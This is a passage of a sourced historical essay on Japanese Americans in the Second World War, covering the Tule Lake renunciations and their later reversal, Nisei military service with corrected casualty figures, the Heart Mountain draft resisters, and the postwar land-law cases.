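In the end, 5,589 people renounced their citizenship, according to Densho's *Renunciation of citizenship*. A summary on a Tule Lake history site, also titled *Legalizing Detention*, reports that 5,461 of them, or 98%, were at Tule Lake. It estimates that 70% of the adult citizens there renounced, while Ngai puts the share at 85%. Using the court's figure of about 7,000 adult citizens at Tule Lake, the share would be 78%.

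Applicants had to be 18, and many were not much older. About one in five of those who later sued had been under 21, the age of legal adulthood at the time.

Far fewer people went to Japan. Densho's *Expatriation/repatriation/deportation* counts 4,724 who left directly from the camps, Issei and Nisei together. About 1,300 were renunciants or their young children, so fewer than a quarter of the renunciants left. More people had once meant to go, but most of the sailings took place after Japan had surrendered and its cities were in ruins.

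The land laws had never barred renunciants from owning farmland, because they were citizens, and renouncing put that right at risk. Edward Ennis, who ran the Justice Department's Alien Enemy Control Unit, told one renunciant who wanted to reverse the decision that a "person of the Japanese race" could not be naturalized. A renunciant was therefore an alien ineligible to citizenship, the phrase California used to bar the Issei from owning farmland. Some also became stateless, because they had never been citizens of Japan.

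### Fear of leaving the camp

The jump from about 600 applications to more than 5,000 within a month suggests the closing of the camps was the main trigger. Until then, anyone classed as disloyal could expect to stay at Tule Lake until the war ended. In December, Army officers began interviewing residents to decide who could return to the coast. According to Ngai, inmates said the officers asked them to choose between leaving the camp and giving up their citizenship. Many concluded that renouncing was the only way to stay.

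The camp's director, Raymond Best, agreed. On January 12 he wrote to Myer that people were renouncing to avoid expulsion, and admitted that neither he nor his staff clearly understood the situation. He asked for a plain promise that nobody would have to leave during the war. On January 29, Myer promised that people could stay at Tule Lake or a similar camp until January 1946, but more than 5,000 had already applied to renounce their citizenship.

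Some people gave up their citizenship so that they could stay in camp, because many families had no home, job or savings. Those who went back to California early reported that their farms had been stolen or ruined and that they could find only menial work. In Placer County, men fired shots at the house of a returning farmer, Sumio Doi, and tried to dynamite his packing shed. On January 7, a gang attacked Nisei soldiers and their relatives at a railway station in Caldwell, Idaho. News of such attacks came too late to explain the December applications, but it fed later rumours at Tule Lake, including one that five Japanese had been killed in Fresno.

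One Issei told a researcher that a white American would worry about soiling his record of loyalty, but that nobody believed Japanese Americans were loyal anyway. He said his family would have the children "renounce citizenship just to stay here". Others were trying to avoid the draft. In some families the son renounced and the daughter did not, which left the family the option of living in either country.

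As with the questionnaire, the land laws may have indirectly increased renunciations and requests to go to Japan by leaving former tenants with nowhere to go. This can't be tested because there is no count of owners and tenants among the renunciants.

### Anger and attachment to Japan

Some people renounced for reasons other than fear of eviction. Minoru Kiyota, a Kibei, called renunciation "the one last thing I could do to express my fury" at the government. Almost as soon as he applied, he realized he had made himself deportable.

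The most direct account of a change of heart comes from a Nisei veteran of the US Army in the First World War, whom Denman quotes at length. He dated his decision to the day DeWitt ordered the removal. He grew more determined when DeWitt refused to exempt veterans, and again on entering Manzanar, where he swore to become wholly Japanese and never do another day's work for the American war effort. He wrote that since he was now disloyal, keeping his citizenship for later use would be greedy. His disaffection was real, and he blamed it on the events of 1942.

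A Nisei woman who joined the pro-Japan groups with her husband told a similar story. She wrote that they had been loyal until confinement turned their citizenship into "scrap-papers", and that they then bowed to the emperor every morning and prayed for Japan's victory. Her anger at the United States had led to her attachment to Japan, so the two are hard to separate.

John Burling, the Justice Department official who ran the first renunciation hearings, attributed renunciation mainly to hurt. In a memorandum of December 23, 1944, he described it as "the injured response of an American boy or girl" rather than a statement of loyalty to Japan. He blamed the removal and the "entire picture of racial discrimination", a phrase that could include older grievances such as the land laws. He still recommended that the attorney general approve every application he had taken.

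Committed supporters of Japan were probably a minority of the renunciants. Between December and May, the government moved 1,061 renunciants and other aliens from Tule Lake to internment camps, chiefly to break up the pro-Japan groups. Even if all 1,061 had been renunciants who sincerely supported Japan, they would have been less than a fifth of all renunciants. Some of the groups' leaders were certainly sincere. Masaru Hashimoto, the secretary of the Hokoku Seinen Dan's central committee, insisted fifty years later that its members had honestly wanted to become good Japanese and had never threatened anyone.

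### Pressure from families and other inmates

The court findings contradict Hashimoto. Miye Mae Murakami, a Nisei, lived in the most pro-Japan part of the camp. Rough-looking men entered the women's washroom to frighten the residents, and she heard that anyone who refused to renounce their citizenship would die as Hitomi had. The trial judge found that she and two other women, Tsutako Sumi and Mutsu Shimizu, had not renounced theirs voluntarily.

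Violence at Tule Lake was real, but it is less convincing as the main cause of the rush to renounce. The pro-Japan groups had campaigned for renunciation since September, but their campaign had produced only about 600 applications by mid-December. On December 27, the Justice Department removed seventy of their leaders, and people kept applying. The trial judge thought the removal had strengthened the remaining leaders. People may also have concluded from it that the government would keep detaining anyone who renounced.

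Ngai raises another doubt by comparing what renunciants wrote in 1944 and 1945 with the sworn statements they made in the 1950s to recover their citizenship. They only occasionally mentioned threats in the earlier statements. A committee of former inmates sent out leading questions for the later ones, such as whether the writer had been afraid to resign from the Hokoku Seinen Dan, and many people had to rewrite their answers three or four times. Ngai does not accuse the renunciants of lying, and she warns that far fewer of the early statements survive.

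In many homes, parents influenced the decision more than gangs did. Issei expected deportation and wanted their children with them. At Manzanar, a 16-year-old asked the community analyst whether his parents had signed him up to go to Japan, because he was afraid to ask them. Another boy learned from the analyst that his father had put him on the list, swore at length, and cancelled the request, but many others gave in to their parents.

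In *Tadayasu Abo v. Clark*, a 1948 case in the Northern District of California, the renunciants and the government agreed on the combination of factors that had led to renunciation, including threats and parental pressure, but disagreed over which mattered most. Thomas and Nishimoto, quoted in Densho Encyclopedia, also listed confinement, the label of disloyalty and public hostility, and described American citizenship as "irreparably depreciated" by the time people gave it up.

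Ngai argues that such accounts make the renunciants look too passive. She thinks most had some attachment to both countries but little patriotism towards either, and made practical choices for their families while they waited to see who won. Her account fits the timing better than mass coercion or mass devotion to Japan, and it also explains why so many people changed their minds in 1945.

### Wayne Collins and the return of citizenship

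Renunciants began writing to withdraw their renunciations in late March 1945, before the hearings had finished. The Justice Department refused all their requests. In July, President Truman authorized the deportation of dangerous enemy aliens. In October, the department told the renunciants, whom it now called "native American aliens", that it would deport them on November 15.

Wayne Collins, a San Francisco lawyer who had challenged the removal in *Korematsu v. United States*, stopped the deportations two days before the deadline. He filed one suit to free the renunciants and another to restore their citizenship. The Justice Department then gave hearings to about 3,300 people who asked for release, and released all but 406.

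Collins argued that the government had put every renunciant under duress by locking them up and letting violent groups operate around them. The national office of the American Civil Liberties Union opposed his approach and backed separate suits for a few clearly loyal people, including Murakami. Her lawyer, A. L. Wirin, blamed coercion by other inmates. That argument was safer for his clients, but it threatened the case for thousands of others, including those who had joined the pro-Japan groups.

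In 1948 Judge Louis Goodman ruled for Collins's clients as a group. The next year, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the Murakami decision, and Chief Judge Denman added that the government's "unnecessarily cruel and inhuman treatment" underlay all the other pressures. But the government appealed Goodman's ruling, in a case covering some 4,315 people. In *McGrath, Atty. Gen. et al. v. Tadayasu Abo et al*, Denman (1951) wrote for a court that refused to grant relief to the whole group. The court let the result stand for 899 people who had been under 21, 58 who had gone to Tule Lake to be with family, and 8 whom it considered mentally incompetent. More than 3,000 others had to prove their cases individually.

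To avoid thousands of trials, the Justice Department agreed to review sworn statements. By 1959 it had received 5,409 requests to restore citizenship and granted 4,978 of them, or 92%. It rejected 347 for what it called reliable evidence of disloyalty. Collins kept working on the cases until 1968, when one of his staff estimated that only 40 or 50 people who wanted their citizenship back still lacked it. He wrote to successful clients, reminding them that they could now buy and lease land.

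The recoveries of citizenship show that very few renunciants remained committed to Japan after its defeat, but they are much weaker evidence of what people wanted in January 1945. The courts asked whether a person had chosen freely, and someone could be both frightened and sincerely hostile to the United States. The Justice Department also rewarded particular explanations by offering in 1956 to restore citizenship to people who blamed coercion at Tule Lake and to wives who blamed their husbands.

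Later testimony has gaps too. The Los Angeles Times' *My mother said, ‘Let’s declare no-no ... we’ll keep the family together.’* reports that some survivors hid their time at Tule Lake even from their children, so those who spoke may not be typical.

The letters of 1945 are better evidence because people wrote them before lawyers helped shape their accounts. The earliest show that some people already regretted renouncing when Japan was clearly losing but still fighting. Others had planned to go to Japan until the war ended. One woman asked for her citizenship back after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima because her husband's parents had probably died there and the couple's plans had changed.

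## What does military service show about loyalty?

While several thousand Nisei at Tule Lake were giving up their citizenship, many more were serving in the US armed forces. About 33,000 Japanese Americans served during the Second World War, and about 800 died or went missing, according to Go For Broke, an organization that preserves the soldiers' history. Their record did more than anything else to persuade the public that the Nisei were loyal. It is good evidence of loyalty among those who volunteered, especially from inside a camp. It is weaker evidence about the effects of exclusion in California, because many of the best-known soldiers came from Hawaii and the Army drafted many others.

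### The Army's changing policy

About 5,000 Nisei were in the Army when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, most of them draftees. *Personal Justice Denied* describes how the Army then barred other Nisei in stages. At first, local draft boards decided whether to take Nisei, and those on the West Coast grew reluctant. On March 30, 1942, the War Department stopped inducting Nisei there. In June it stopped accepting them anywhere, with rare exceptions, "regardless of citizenship status or other factors". In September the Selective Service put them in class IV-C, the category for enemy aliens. The treatment of Nisei already in uniform depended on their commanding officers, some of whom discharged them without explanation.

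Few Nisei could join the Army in 1942, so their absence is no evidence of whether they were willing to serve. War Department officials who worked on recruitment reported that many Nisei were bitter about being refused.

In October 1942, Elmer Davis, who ran the government's wartime information agency, asked President Roosevelt to let the Nisei volunteer. Japan was telling people in the Philippines and Burma that this was a racial war, and Davis wanted to be able to deny this truthfully. He and his deputy, the former WRA director Milton Eisenhower, did not ask for a draft because they thought it would "hardly be fair to evacuate people and then impose normal draft procedures".

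Secretary of War Henry Stimson agreed that the Army could not permanently exclude citizens because of their race. On January 28, 1943, he announced a combat team of Nisei volunteers. McCloy's staff also hoped that the team would help get people out of the camps. They worried that if the Army recruited Nisei without easing other restrictions, critics would accuse it of using them as "cannon fodder".

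A year later the government restored the draft for Nisei, including those in the camps. Davis and Eisenhower's objection still applied, because most of these men's families were still confined.

### The 100th Battalion and the 442nd

The first Nisei combat unit came from Hawaii. In February 1942, the War Department wanted to discharge the Nisei soldiers there, but General Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, needed the men and thought well of them. He proposed putting them in a separate battalion and sending it to the mainland. In June, 1,432 men sailed for training in Wisconsin, and their unit became the 100th Infantry Battalion.

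The 100th went into combat at Salerno, Italy, in September 1943. According to the National Park Service's *Military Service*, a chapter of the federal commission's report, the battalion had 78 men killed and 239 wounded or injured in its first six weeks. When it left the front line in March 1944, it was down to 521 effective soldiers.

The volunteers of 1943 formed the 442nd Regimental Combat Team, which reached Italy in June 1944 and absorbed the 100th. That autumn the Army sent it to the Vosges mountains in eastern France. The 442nd fought for six days to reach a battalion of Texans that German troops had trapped there, and suffered about 800 casualties in a week. By the end of the Vosges fighting, the combat team had fewer than half its original men. It returned to Italy in 1945, climbed into the Apennines at night and broke through a fortified German line.

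### How many casualties and medals?

The most widely repeated figure about these units, 9,486 Purple Hearts, is wrong. The U.S. Army's *Key Military Unit* (2025) credits the 442nd's soldiers with that many of the medals, which are given to those killed or wounded by an enemy. Go For Broke gives the same number but warns that the totals are disputed.

The figure of 9,486 Purple Hearts is probably a count of all casualties that someone mistook for a count of medals. The Japanese American Veterans Association's *100th Infantry Battalion and 442nd Regimental Combat Team* reports that the unit's own records at the end of the war showed 4,349 men killed or wounded in battle. They also showed 4,881 casualties from causes such as frostbite, trench foot and battle fatigue, for which the Army does not award Purple Hearts. The total, 9,230, is close to 9,486. The commission's report gives 9,486 as the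 number of casualties and lists only "more than 3,600" Purple Hearts. The National Archives' *The Purple Heart Battalion* likewise gives almost 10,000 casualties but a little over 4,000 Purple Hearts.

| 100th and 442nd combined | Commonly repeated | Better supported |
|---|---|---|
| Men who served | 14,000 or 18,000 | Over 10,000 |
| Purple Hearts | 9,486 | Over 4,000 |
| Killed or wounded in battle | 9,486 | 4,349 |
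| Casualty rate | 314% | About 43 for every 100 who served, at most |
| Medals of Honor | 21 | 21, but only one by 1982 |

The 314% rate divides all casualties over two years, including frostbite cases, by an original infantry strength of about 3,000, which leaves out the thousands of replacements who were also at risk. The rate of 43 per 100 divides battle casualties alone by the number of people who served. Some men were wounded more than once, so the share of soldiers hit was below 43%.

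The total of 18,143 individual decorations is also doubtful. The medals itemized in the commission's report add up to only about 4,800. Counts of Bronze Stars range from 810 to more than 5,000, partly because the Army later offered the medal to anyone who had earned a combat infantryman's badge, and many veterans never claimed it. The Army still calls the 442nd its most decorated unit for its size and length of service, and that may well be true, but nobody can check it properly while the totals are so uncertain.

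These corrections matter because people have used the numbers as proof of loyalty, and that proof shouldn't depend on a clerical mistake. The corrections don't make the fighting any less dangerous.

### The linguists

Japanese American soldiers in Italy and France were fighting Germany, so their service was not direct evidence against the accusation that they would help Japan. The record of the Military Intelligence Service is more relevant because it used Nisei as interpreters and translators in the Pacific.

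The Army opened a Japanese language school in San Francisco in November 1941, five weeks before Pearl Harbor. The National Park Service counts 58 Japanese Americans among the school's first 60 students. The school moved to Minnesota in 1942. By the time it closed in 1946, it had trained about 6,000 men, 3,700 of whom served in combat areas before Japan surrendered. They questioned prisoners, persuaded Japanese soldiers to surrender, and translated captured orders, maps and diaries. An early find on Guadalcanal was a list of the Japanese navy's ships with their call signs and code names. Later, linguists translated Japan's naval battle plan for the Philippines.

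Unlike most Japanese Americans, these linguists had access to secrets that Japan badly wanted. A translator who sympathized with Japan could have mistranslated an order or left out a warning. The commission's account mentions no one who did, though it is a tribute as well as a history. General Charles Willoughby, the chief of intelligence in the southwest Pacific, believed that the linguists had shortened the war by two years. His claim is better read as praise than as an estimate, since the whole war against Japan lasted less than four years.

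The best linguists were often Kibei, because most other Nisei knew too little Japanese. Recruiters visited the camps in the autumn of 1942, and by the end of the year 167 men had qualified. *The Loyalty Crisis at Manzanar* notes that many were Kibei and that Tule Lake supplied more of them than any other camp. A few months later, the board that screened Nisei for release began treating a Japanese education as a warning sign. Part of the Army was then recommending that the WRA keep Kibei confined, even though another part trusted them with captured battle plans.

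The service of Kibei, Japanese Americans schooled in Japan, as Army linguists shows that schooling in Japan was a poor test of whom to trust. It doesn't show that the Kibei in general were loyal, because the Army selected its linguists and joining was one of the few ways to leave camp in 1942.

### Few volunteers from the camps

When Army recruiters came to the camps in February 1943, they expected about 3,000 volunteers, though some accounts put the target at 2,000. By the end of June they had 1,208. The camps held about 21,000 male citizens of military age, so fewer than 6% volunteered. If only 10,000 of these men were eligible, as the War Department had estimated, the share was about 12%. The National Archives gives a count of 2,100 volunteers, which may include men who joined later or after leaving camp.

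Men had several reasons not to volunteer. The Army was asking them to fight for liberty while it guarded their parents in the camps. Some objected to a segregated unit as another form of discrimination, since German and Italian Americans entered the Army through the ordinary draft. Some had ageing parents who would be left alone, and some feared that the Japanese government would punish their relatives in Japan. Volunteering could also make a man unpopular. One volunteer recalled that people he knew stopped speaking to him, and that older men asked his father why he had let his son volunteer.

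The number of volunteers ranged from 40 at Rohwer, about 2.5% of the Nisei men who had registered there, to 236 at Poston, about 7%. Yet about one in five men at both camps refused allegiance on the questionnaire, so willingness to swear allegiance was evidently different from willingness to enlist. Across all ten camps, about 15,200 Nisei men registered without answering no to Question 28. More than nine in ten of them did not volunteer, but few people would call a white American disloyal for waiting to be drafted.

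### Why did so many more volunteer in Hawaii?

Nearly 10,000 Nisei volunteered in Hawaii, about a third of those of draft age, although the Army had asked for only 1,500. The commission treated the contrast between volunteering in Hawaii and in the camps as a measure of the harm done by removal. Hawaii is the best comparison available, but it differed from the mainland in several ways at once.

| | Mainland camps | Hawaii |
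|---|---|---|
| Nisei men of military age | About 21,000 | About 30,000 |
| Volunteers in early 1943 | 1,208 | Nearly 10,000 |
| Share who volunteered | Under 6% | About a third |
| Treatment in 1942 | Removal of nearly everyone from the West Coast | Detention of about 1% |
| Japanese share of the population before the war | Under 2% in California | Over 35% |
| Issei and farmland | Most coastal states barred them from owning or leasing it | Closed to them as homesteads on public land |
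| Issei and citizenship | Barred | Barred |

The U.S. Congress (1910) closed public homestead land in the territory of Hawaii to any alien who had not declared an intention to become a citizen. This shut out the Issei without naming them, much as California's law did three years later. A homesteader could not sell or lease the land to an alien without official consent, and the territory could take back land that changed hands illegally. The later text of these rules, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commissioner of public lands*, also reserved certain house lots on public land for citizens and people who had declared that intention.

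The rules covered only public land, according to Justia's *2020 US Code*, so they were narrower than California's ban, which also applied to private farmland. But the Library of Congress describes plantation-era Hawaii as an oligarchy dominated by large commercial interests, where Japanese immigrants struggled to make lives for themselves. Plantation workers may have found it hard to buy a farm even where the law allowed it, so Hawaii is a poor guide to how Issei families would have behaved if they had been free to own land.

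Another reason the land laws are unlikely to explain the gap in volunteering is that the potential volunteers were Nisei, who as citizens could own land in both places. Resentment over their parents' exclusion might have made some Californians less willing to serve, but it would have had to be very strong to produce a sixfold difference.

Removal is a far more direct explanation for the difference in volunteering between Hawaii and the camps. In Hawaii, the government detained fewer than 2,000 of the nearly 158,000 people of Japanese descent. A volunteer there could leave his parents at home, often with jobs, while a volunteer from the camps left his parents behind barbed wire.

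On March 13, 1942, Roosevelt approved a plan to send people of Japanese descent from Hawaii to the mainland, starting with about 20,000 whom officials considered potentially dangerous. The National Park Service's *Hawaii*, another chapter of the commission's report, explains that General Emmons delayed the plan by raising practical objections. Ships and building materials were scarce, and he could not repair Pearl Harbor's defences without workers of Japanese descent, who made up over 90% of the carpenters and nearly all the transport workers.

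Hawaii avoided mass removal partly because of the size of its Japanese population, so it is hard to separate the effects of these two factors on volunteering. A large population may also have encouraged volunteering directly. Anti-Japanese groups were weaker in Hawaii, and Nisei there already taught in schools, practised law and held local office. They may have been more confident that their service would be valued, and many could enlist alongside their friends.

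Hawaii's Nisei also faced suspicion. All residents lived under martial law, and Japanese aliens could not move house, change jobs or meet in groups of more than ten without permission. In January 1942 the Army dismissed 317 Nisei from the Hawaii Territorial Guard without explanation. Some of the university students among them petitioned General Emmons for useful work, and in February he let them form a labour unit of 160 men, the Varsity Victory Volunteers. The dismissal had insulted them, but they still had their homes, and Emmons, who had the power to remedy the insult, listened to them.

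A better test would compare men in the camps with mainland Nisei who had never been confined. Several hundred Nisei volunteered from the mainland outside the camps, but it is unclear how many were eligible or how many had recently left a camp, so there is no useful volunteer rate to compare. The evidence from Hawaii therefore supports removal as the main cause, with population and local politics as likely contributors, and gives little support to the land laws as a cause.

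### The draft resisters at Heart Mountain

When the draft returned in January 1944, the remaining men had to choose whether to serve. At Heart Mountain, in Wyoming, some refused to serve unless the government first restored their rights.

Their organization, the Fair Play Committee, formed around Kiyoshi Okamoto, a persistent critic of the camp's administrators who had earlier called himself a "Fair Play Committee of One". Densho Encyclopedia's *Heart Mountain Fair Play Committee*, by Eric Muller, reports that members paid $2 and had to be American citizens, loyal to the United States, and willing to join the Army if the government first restored their legal rights. The committee barred men who had answered no to Questions 27 and 28. It wanted a test case on whether the government could lawfully draft people it had imprisoned, and it did not want its members mistaken for pacifists or supporters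 of Japan.

Sixty men came to the first public meeting on February 8. Yosh Kuromiya, one of the resisters, recalled in a 2004 talk that he first went to learn what moral and legal justification there was for their continued detention. In *The Trial of the 63* (2004), he attributes the organized resistance at Heart Mountain largely to the committee, since no other camp had an equivalent.

At first the committee only asked the government to clarify the rights of the Nisei, but on March 4 it announced that its members would refuse the Army's physical examinations. It described the draft from the camps as "unjust, unconstitutional, and against all principles of civilized usage" in a statement reproduced in Military Times' *The Japanese American draft dodgers of WWII* (2025). Twelve men missed their examinations within a week, and federal marshals began making arrests at the end of the month.

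In June, 63 men went on trial together in Cheyenne, the largest mass trial in Wyoming's history. They argued that their removal and confinement had been unlawful. Judge T. Blake Kennedy did not accept this as a defence for refusing an order to report. He convicted them all and sentenced each to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. According to the National Park Service, the Supreme Court declined in May 1945 to review a ruling that men in the camps could not refuse the draft. One federal judge, Louis Goodman, who later ruled for the renunciants, took the opposite view and dismissed charges against a group of resisters from Tule Lake in July 1944.

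Most of the committee's leaders were too old for the draft, so prosecutors charged them with conspiring to advise others to resist. That autumn a jury convicted seven of them and acquitted James Omura, a Denver newspaperman who had supported the committee in print. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 1945 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

Another 22 men from Heart Mountain resisted after the June trial, for a total of 85. *Resistance at Heart Mountain* (In The Fray) reports that 700 men from the camp appeared for their examinations, so roughly one in nine refused. About half of the 700 entered the Army, and 11 of them died. Courts convicted 267 men from the ten camps of draft evasion, according to Densho's *Draft resistance*. Kutay's *Sixty-three Japanese Americans resist draft at Heart Mountain, Wyoming* (2021) gives a total of 315 resisters. Both counts can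 be right, since not everyone who resisted was convicted. President Truman pardoned the resisters in December 1947.

### Were the resisters loyal?

The men knew they might never have to keep their promise to serve, because the government was unlikely to free their families and restore their rights before the next draft call. A man who simply feared combat could have joined the committee and chosen three years in prison over the infantry.

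Other evidence makes that reading less convincing. Men elsewhere tried to avoid the draft by asking to go to Japan or renouncing their citizenship. The committee's members insisted on their citizenship and went to court as citizens. In Hirschman's terms, this was voice, and it lost them the approval of many people around them. The Heart Mountain Wyoming Foundation's *Draft Resisters* describes pressure to comply from both their families and the wider camp.

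In 1944 the men complained about mass removal, imprisonment and the segregated regiment. Muller does not list the land laws among their grievances. This would be expected if removal had caused their disaffection, but a committee building a legal case against the draft also had little reason to raise a law about farms.

The Japanese American Citizens League strongly opposed the resisters. In November 1942 it had asked Roosevelt to restore the draft for Nisei so that they could, in the words of PBS SoCal's *In Times of War*, "prove their Americanism with their own blood". Both sides accepted that citizens had a duty to serve. The league thought service would win back the rights of the Nisei, while the committee thought a government had to respect those rights before it could demand service.

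The camp newspaper, the *Heart Mountain Sentinel*, printed editorials and letters attacking the committee. In *‘WE MUST! WE WILL! WE CAN!’*, a study of the camp newspapers, Hale (2026) finds passionate debate about the draft in the *Sentinel*, while the paper at Minidoka filled most of its pages with the exploits of Nisei soldiers. The WRA had the final say over what these papers printed, so their patriotism does not reliably show what readers thought. League members and veterans shunned the resisters for decades after the war, and many people confused them with those who had answered no on the questionnaire.

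### From service to loyalty

The soldiers' story shaped public ideas of Japanese American loyalty for decades, as Muller notes in the abstract of his study of the resisters. Terry Shima, a veteran of the 442nd, still argues that the Army's praise of the unit "validated Nisei loyalty" and that Truman's review of the unit in 1946 removed the stigma of disloyalty.

Military service was a way to win over people who doubted the Nisei, but it is more limited evidence of what Japanese Americans felt. The original members of the 100th came from Hawaii, which also supplied several times as many volunteers for the 442nd as the camps did. Most of these men had never lived under California's land law or in a camp, so their service cannot show how Japanese Americans in California reacted to either.

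Volunteers formed the 442nd, but from 1944 the Army could replace the unit's losses with draftees, who would have gone to prison if they refused to serve. A draftee's presence at the front is therefore weak evidence of loyalty. How hard he fought is better evidence, but soldiers also fight for the men beside them, for their own reputation and to stay alive.

Even volunteers had mixed reasons. Some believed in the country, some wanted to get out of camp or help their families, and others wanted to answer the accusation that they were disloyal. Masato Nakagawa, remembering the friends who died in Europe, told the commission that it was a high price but that "it was to prove our loyalty". A man who felt he had to prove his loyalty may have been deeply attached to the United States, afraid of what would happen to his family if he did not, or both. A casualty list does not show which of these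 motives he had.

The 1,208 volunteers from the camps are still some of the best evidence of attachment to the United States. They could legally have stayed in the camps in February 1943, and some of their neighbours despised them for going. Fear of the government explains their choice less easily than it explains answering yes on the loyalty questionnaire. Their choice shows that exclusion and removal had not destroyed everyone's attachment. But only about one in 17 Nisei men in the camps volunteered, and their choice doesn't show how the others felt.

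The country also demanded this proof of Nisei but not of German and Italian Americans, who could be brave or cowardly soldiers, or stay at home in war industries, without the public drawing conclusions about everyone of their ancestry. Even a Nisei with a good service record was not always accepted as loyal. Sergeant George Otsuka had helped rescue the trapped Texans in the Vosges, but in August 1946 the *Houston Press* reported that people were warning him to "keep away" from a farm he planned to buy. Readers responded strongly in his favour, and he moved to the farm without further trouble.

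## Did legal equality and redress after the war restore trust?

Between 1948 and 1956, courts, Congress and California's voters removed the laws that had kept the Issei from owning farmland and becoming citizens. In 1988 Congress apologized for the incarceration and offered survivors money. Some Japanese Americans regained confidence in the country, and more than half the Issei in a large 1960s survey had become citizens. The same survey suggests that people who had been confined, and their relatives, took slightly less interest in American politics than other Japanese Americans did.

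### The Oyamas' eight acres

In 1934 Kajiro Oyama, an Issei farmer, paid $4,000 for six acres in Chula Vista, near San Diego, and had the seller deed the land to his six-year-old son, Fred. California's courts had long accepted such gifts. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oyama et al. v. California* (1948), he acted openly. A local court appointed him Fred's guardian and twice let him borrow $4,000 against the land to pay for the next season's crops, after notices ran in a newspaper. In 1937 he paid $1,500 for two adjoining acres, and a court confirmed the sale to Fred.

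The family moved to Utah in 1942, during the short period when the Army let people leave the coast on their own. In 1944, when Fred was 16 and the Army still barred him from going home, California sued to take both parcels.

The state's main witness was John Kurfurst, a neighbour who had looked after the land, but much of his testimony helped Fred. He had sent the rent to Fred through the WRA, and he had once heard Kajiro say that "some day the boy will have a good piece of property". Kajiro drove from Utah for the hearing but did not testify. His lawyer explained that he spoke little English. The judge decided that the gifts were a trick to evade the land law, for four reasons:

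- Kajiro had paid for the land, and the law presumed that an ineligible alien who did this meant to evade it.
- He had put the land in the name of a small child.
- He had not filed the yearly reports that the law required of guardians.
- He had not testified.

California's supreme court agreed, but in January 1948 the US Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Vinson noted that if an English or Chinese father bought land in his son's name, California presumed a gift and anyone who disputed it had to prove otherwise, whereas Fred had to prove that his gift was real. The state courts had found it suspicious that Kajiro could no longer sell or mortgage the land freely, although in any other family this would have been evidence of a genuine gift. Vinson also doubted that Kajiro had needed to file reports before 1943, and he knew of no other case in which a child had been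 penalized for a guardian's mistakes.

The Court ruled that California had discriminated against a citizen because his father, Kajiro, was Japanese. It did not decide whether the state could bar Kajiro himself from owning land, though four of the six justices in the majority would have struck down the whole law. The ruling therefore protected the Nisei but left the ban on their parents in place.

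### How the seizure affected Fred Oyama

Fred Oyama described his feelings in a 2008 letter to the law professor Rose Cuison Villazor, which she quotes in *Rediscovering Oyama v. California*. He had known that removal violated his rights, but he accepted it because the president wanted it, and he looked forward to proving his loyalty in the armed forces. The land suit ended that wish. He wrote, "When they took our home, I changed my attitude completely". He added that he could never be hostile to the United States, but that he was bitterly disappointed and "felt like a man without a country".

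This is unusually direct evidence that a land law damaged someone's attachment to the United States. In the questionnaire answers and renunciations, people mostly blamed removal instead. But Oyama described disaffection and explicitly denied any hostility. He was also writing 64 years later, and his memory of losing a home does not quite fit Kurfurst's testimony that the family had moved off the land several years before 1942. Removal made the seizure worse, because the state sued while the family could not return.

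His experience was uncommon too. California's lawsuits from 1944 to 1948 took land or money from only about twenty families, according to the National Park Service. The land laws left most farmers renting on poor terms, which may have caused less anger than losing land they already held.

Winning the case seems to have restored much of Oyama's trust. His daughter Phyllis told The LA Local in 2026 that the ruling convinced him the system worked and that he was very proud to be an American. His parents later became citizens. But the family never went back to the farm, because his mother thought it was bad luck and wanted to sell it.

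### *Fujii* and the end of the land law

The *Oyama* ruling also helped other people. Four months later the US Supreme Court relied on it in *Shelley v. Kraemer*, which stopped courts from enforcing private agreements that kept people out of housing because of their race. The Court then ruled in *Takahashi v. Fish and Game Commission* that California could not deny commercial fishing licences to aliens ineligible to citizenship. In 1949 Oregon's supreme court struck down the state's alien land law.

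California still banned Issei from owning land. Sei Fujii, who had come from Japan in 1903 and edited a Los Angeles newspaper, tested the ban in 1948 by buying a lot in Boyle Heights, where he wanted to build a house. Densho Encyclopedia's *Fujii v. California* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union helped him but the JACL, which he had long opposed, did not.

Fujii's lot was not farmland, but the 1911 treaty that had protected the Issei's houses and shops had lapsed in January 1940. The state's attorney general argued that Fujii could not buy any land.

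A trial judge upheld the land law in 1949. The next year an appeals court struck it down for violating the United Nations Charter, which caused a national argument over whether the charter could override American laws. In April 1952 the Supreme Court of California rejected the argument about the charter but held, by four votes to three, that the land law violated the Fourteenth Amendment (*Sei Fujii v. State of California*, 1952).

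Chief Justice Phil Gibson answered Justice Butler's 1923 claim that people who could not become citizens had no interest in the state's welfare. He reasoned that eligibility for citizenship did not determine a person's loyalty, and that an Issei with a home in California, American children to educate and a living to earn had the same interest in the country's security as any other immigrant. Gibson also concluded that the law's real purpose was to end Japanese competition in farming.

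Gibson avoided Butler's circular reasoning, but he did not examine how the Issei had behaved or what they felt. He required the state to show that they were dangerous, and it had not done so.

Soon afterwards, the California Supreme Court applied *Fujii* to five citizen brothers who wanted to build a house for their widowed mother. Within weeks of *Fujii*, Congress ended the racial bar on naturalization, so the phrase "aliens ineligible to citizenship" no longer applied to the Issei.

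In 1954, 72% of California's voters approved equal property rights for resident foreigners who were eligible for citizenship, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 18, Property Ownership Rights for Foreigners Amendment (1954)*. Two years later, voters repealed the 1920 land law by 66.8% to 33.2%, according to UC Law SF's *Repealing Alien Land Law* (1956). A headline in Pacific Citizen (1956) called the number of votes against repeal significant. Nearly 1.4 million people had voted to keep a law that the ballot summary described as inoperative, though some may have misunderstood the question. Still, voters had approved the same law by about three to one in 1920, so opinion had changed a great deal.

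### How many Issei became citizens?

The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 let the Issei apply for citizenship. The best evidence of how many did so comes from a survey of mainland Japanese Americans between 1962 and 1968, analysed in *The Political Consequences of Ethnically Targeted Incarceration* by Komisarchik, Sen and Velez. Of the 1,047 Issei in the sample, 591 (56%) were citizens, and only 22 of them had become citizens before 1941. Some of those 22 may have been veterans of the First World War, whom Congress had made eligible for citizenship in 1935.

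The Issei in the survey were 72 years old on average, so many had waited until their late fifties or sixties to apply. The number who applied is good evidence that decades of exclusion, followed by removal, had not permanently turned most of them against the United States. But citizenship brought practical benefits, such as the vote and protection from deportation, and the law excused many older residents from the English test. The survey also missed people who had left for Japan or died. The other 44% were not necessarily alienated, since some may have been too old or ill to apply, or seen little use in citizenship.

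### The campaign for redress

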